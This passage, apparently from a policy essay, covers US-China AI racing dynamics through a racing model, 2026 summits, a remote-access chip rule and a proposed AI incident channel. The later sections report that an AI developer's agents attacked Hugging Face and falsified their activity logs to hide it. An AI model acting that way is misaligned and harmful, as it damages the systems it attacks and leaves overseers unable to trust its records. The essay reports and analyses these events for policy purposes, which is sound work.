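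This view is a useful corrective to talk of a race, but it is less useful for judging danger. An open-weight model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous if its home government cares mainly about factories. Moonshot and Z.ai also compare their models with the best American ones on the same tests, whatever Beijing emphasises in its plans. This view depends the most on China specialists of the three, because benchmarks can't show what Chinese leaders want.

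### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that helps explain why the same thin lead can support opposite policies. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

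A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take a leader and one rival who know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the rival lets the leader win at safety s, it can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then roughly what it can expect. Cutting corners therefore pays if

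s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s > Δ / e

The highest safety the leader can keep is thus Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit without the intermediate steps.

With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader with the smaller lead can't keep safety at 0.5, because its rival would expect a payoff of 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking. The rival would overtake, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to win. If e falls to 0.1, the same lead of 0.1 allows full safety.

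The formula therefore supports both widening the lead and reducing hostility. Export controls are meant to increase Δ, and diplomacy can reduce e. For the United States, the relevant e is its rival's, which is how much China expects to lose if America wins safely, and American statements can change it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in November, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's term for advanced AI, short for super intelligence. If Chinese leaders believe him, their e is close to 1.

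A policy can change both the lead and e. Suppose chip controls double the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also convince Beijing that the United States means to hold China back permanently, which raises e from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.25 both before and after the controls. If the controls raise e by less than that, the leader can maintain a higher safety level. Nobody has measured e, so we can't tell from the model which of these is happening.

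Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances for two teams whose capabilities may fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity reduces the danger in every row, but the teams are safest when neither knows who is ahead. This is a problem for analysts who estimate the capability gap, because in the model an accurate estimate can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement needs. In practice, governments without good estimates may act on a rumour that the other side is about to win, which the model doesn't allow for.

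The model also assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release new models every few months. It treats safety purely as a cost, but a commenter on a LessWrong page tagged *ai arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all. And it treats each team's capability as fixed, but a Chinese developer may improve by distilling American models, so an American company that moves faster doesn't necessarily pull further ahead.

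The main difficulty is deciding who the teams are. Δ is the best team's lead over the next best. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, so the leading company's closest rival is probably another American company. If the teams are companies rather than countries, holding China back does not increase the lead that limits the leader's safety. American companies would first have to agree among themselves.

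### The meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two presidents wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which collects specialists' views, expressed less certainty about how much the new channels for consultation would deliver.

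In September, during trade talks in the United States, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported this from a briefing by China's commerce ministry. Xi then spent three days in Washington late that month, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts told CBS that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

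Neither government agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed China's position was the same. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks had not covered sales of advanced chips, which he called the "crown jewels" of American technology, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

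Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American aims for the AI dialogue with China in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in control of the technology. He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

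Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since an AI system that picked targets for a small raid might break the first and satisfy the second.

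China's account was vaguer. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The report also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how the understanding would work or who would check compliance.

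Such an understanding doesn't require the US lead to be thin. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more decisions, if China agrees with it.

By early December, a fourth meeting was days away, at the G20 summit in Miami. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told an audience in Washington that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change there, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In the racing model, this is an attempt to lower China's e. Colby also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, and Chinese officials may find that more credible than his reassurances.

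### A chip rule three days before the summit

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, BIS announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Earlier controls covered only sales and shipments, so a Chinese developer could legally train a model on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre.

Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

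The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, so a company renting 750 chips could repeat the run in about five months. The rule therefore allows a run like the one that alarmed investors in January 2025, though leading developers almost certainly used far more computing power by late 2026.

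The rule fits the case for defending a thin lead, but other pressures help explain its timing. The Commerce Department had just faced criticism over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Bessent had publicly called the department late to act, and that Trump suggested it might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Trump often threatens or takes action against Chinese technology before meeting Xi.

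Beijing went ahead with the summit anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and a warm tone, and notes that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Beijing had retaliated against the affiliates rule a year earlier, and Kessler had reportedly been wary of provoking it since. A specialist would use this sort of evidence to advise Kessler on what Beijing will tolerate. But one calm week doesn't prove that he was too cautious, because China could still retaliate and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

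Bessent was pursuing both policies. BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Bessent was also the official promoting the AI dialogue. He told CNBC that an agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That was true of everything the two governments had agreed to by then, since none of it required either country to give up chips, models or speed. The argument that a thin lead makes cooperation necessary calls for both countries to give up much more. Chan, of Brookings, told the news agency AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

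### Why the governments started talking

The public record doesn't show what persuaded either government to hold talks on AI, but the dates rule out some explanations. Reuters first reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). OpenAI had concluded only the day before that its own agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that month, according to its technical report on the incident. The governments can hardly have planned a dialogue overnight, so the incident did not prompt it. Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was probably also too late to have done so. R1 had been out for 18 months, so the dates don't rule it out.

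Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from April, fits the timing of the talks better. If Gewirtz is right about its effect on Beijing, an American lead in hacking did more to bring China to the talks than a narrower gap between American and Chinese AI did.

Washington's motives are harder to judge. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Chan thinks confidence explains more, because Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Trump told a reporter after the Shenzhen meeting, "We're leading in AI by a lot," but this is only modest evidence for Chan's view because presidents rarely admit to fear.

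In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) saw the September pact as an acknowledgement that China is serious competition. But a warning channel would be useful even if China were three years behind, because an American AI agent could still break into a Chinese power company by accident. Trade is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pact, since the dialogue took place within the trade talks and both governments wanted to extend their truce.

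The agent incidents probably had more influence on what the governments agreed in September than on their decision to meet. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Australian government health data portal had been breached. Bessent spent part of the weekend before the summit on the incident channel. If an agent built by an American company had broken into a Chinese government system that month, there would have been no agreed way to tell Beijing that it was an accident.

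### Work that an incident channel creates

The governments did not define an incident in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant specializing in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. The Australian breach would not meet Triolo's test because it happened in a third country.

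If the threshold is too low, each government will have to tell its main rival about weaknesses that caused little harm, but if it is too high, the warning may arrive after the other side has started to retaliate. To negotiate the threshold, American officials would need to know what Chinese companies already report to their own authorities and which Chinese agency would object to passing it on. Triolo points out that both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, since neither can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of. Even a company may not know at once, since OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible.

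Verification is harder still. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An American official might offer Beijing the agents' activity logs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified logs to hide their actions. Engineers would have to find records that an agent could not have altered, and officials would have to decide how much to show a rival. A China specialist could help them judge what evidence Chinese investigators would believe and whether a Chinese denial came from someone in a position to know.

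The two governments also describe their September agreement in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both texts.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
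| Human control, as described in November | Humans involved in any military decisions | AI remains under human control |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to" the American position and respects the American wording. A specialist would recognize this as a polite way of not agreeing. The disagreement could matter in practice because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while a Chinese official might think it limits the channel to the most powerful systems. The phrase "loss of control" could cause worse trouble in a crisis if, as Gewirtz says, Chinese officials also use it to mean losing political control.

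Greer said most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to contact. In the US, the Treasury has led the talks, BIS has expertise in chips, and the testing centre at NIST has expertise in models but few staff. In China, the commerce ministry announced the September dialogue and the foreign ministry announced the channel. Triolo expects the channel to need some technical staff of its own, perhaps within existing safety institutions. He thinks it will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

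This doesn't require many people. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. With a few engineers and negotiators, each government might need a dozen or two. On the American side, recruits with good contacts in China might have trouble getting a security clearance.

The testing exchange that Bessent described could create more work than the channel, because officials would have to compare two countries' methods in detail. In Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the dialogue had held a separate November session by then or whether the presidents' meeting took its place. Judging by the military talks, the details could take a long time to settle. Beijing revealed after the September summit that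 the two armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and they had not finished it in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.
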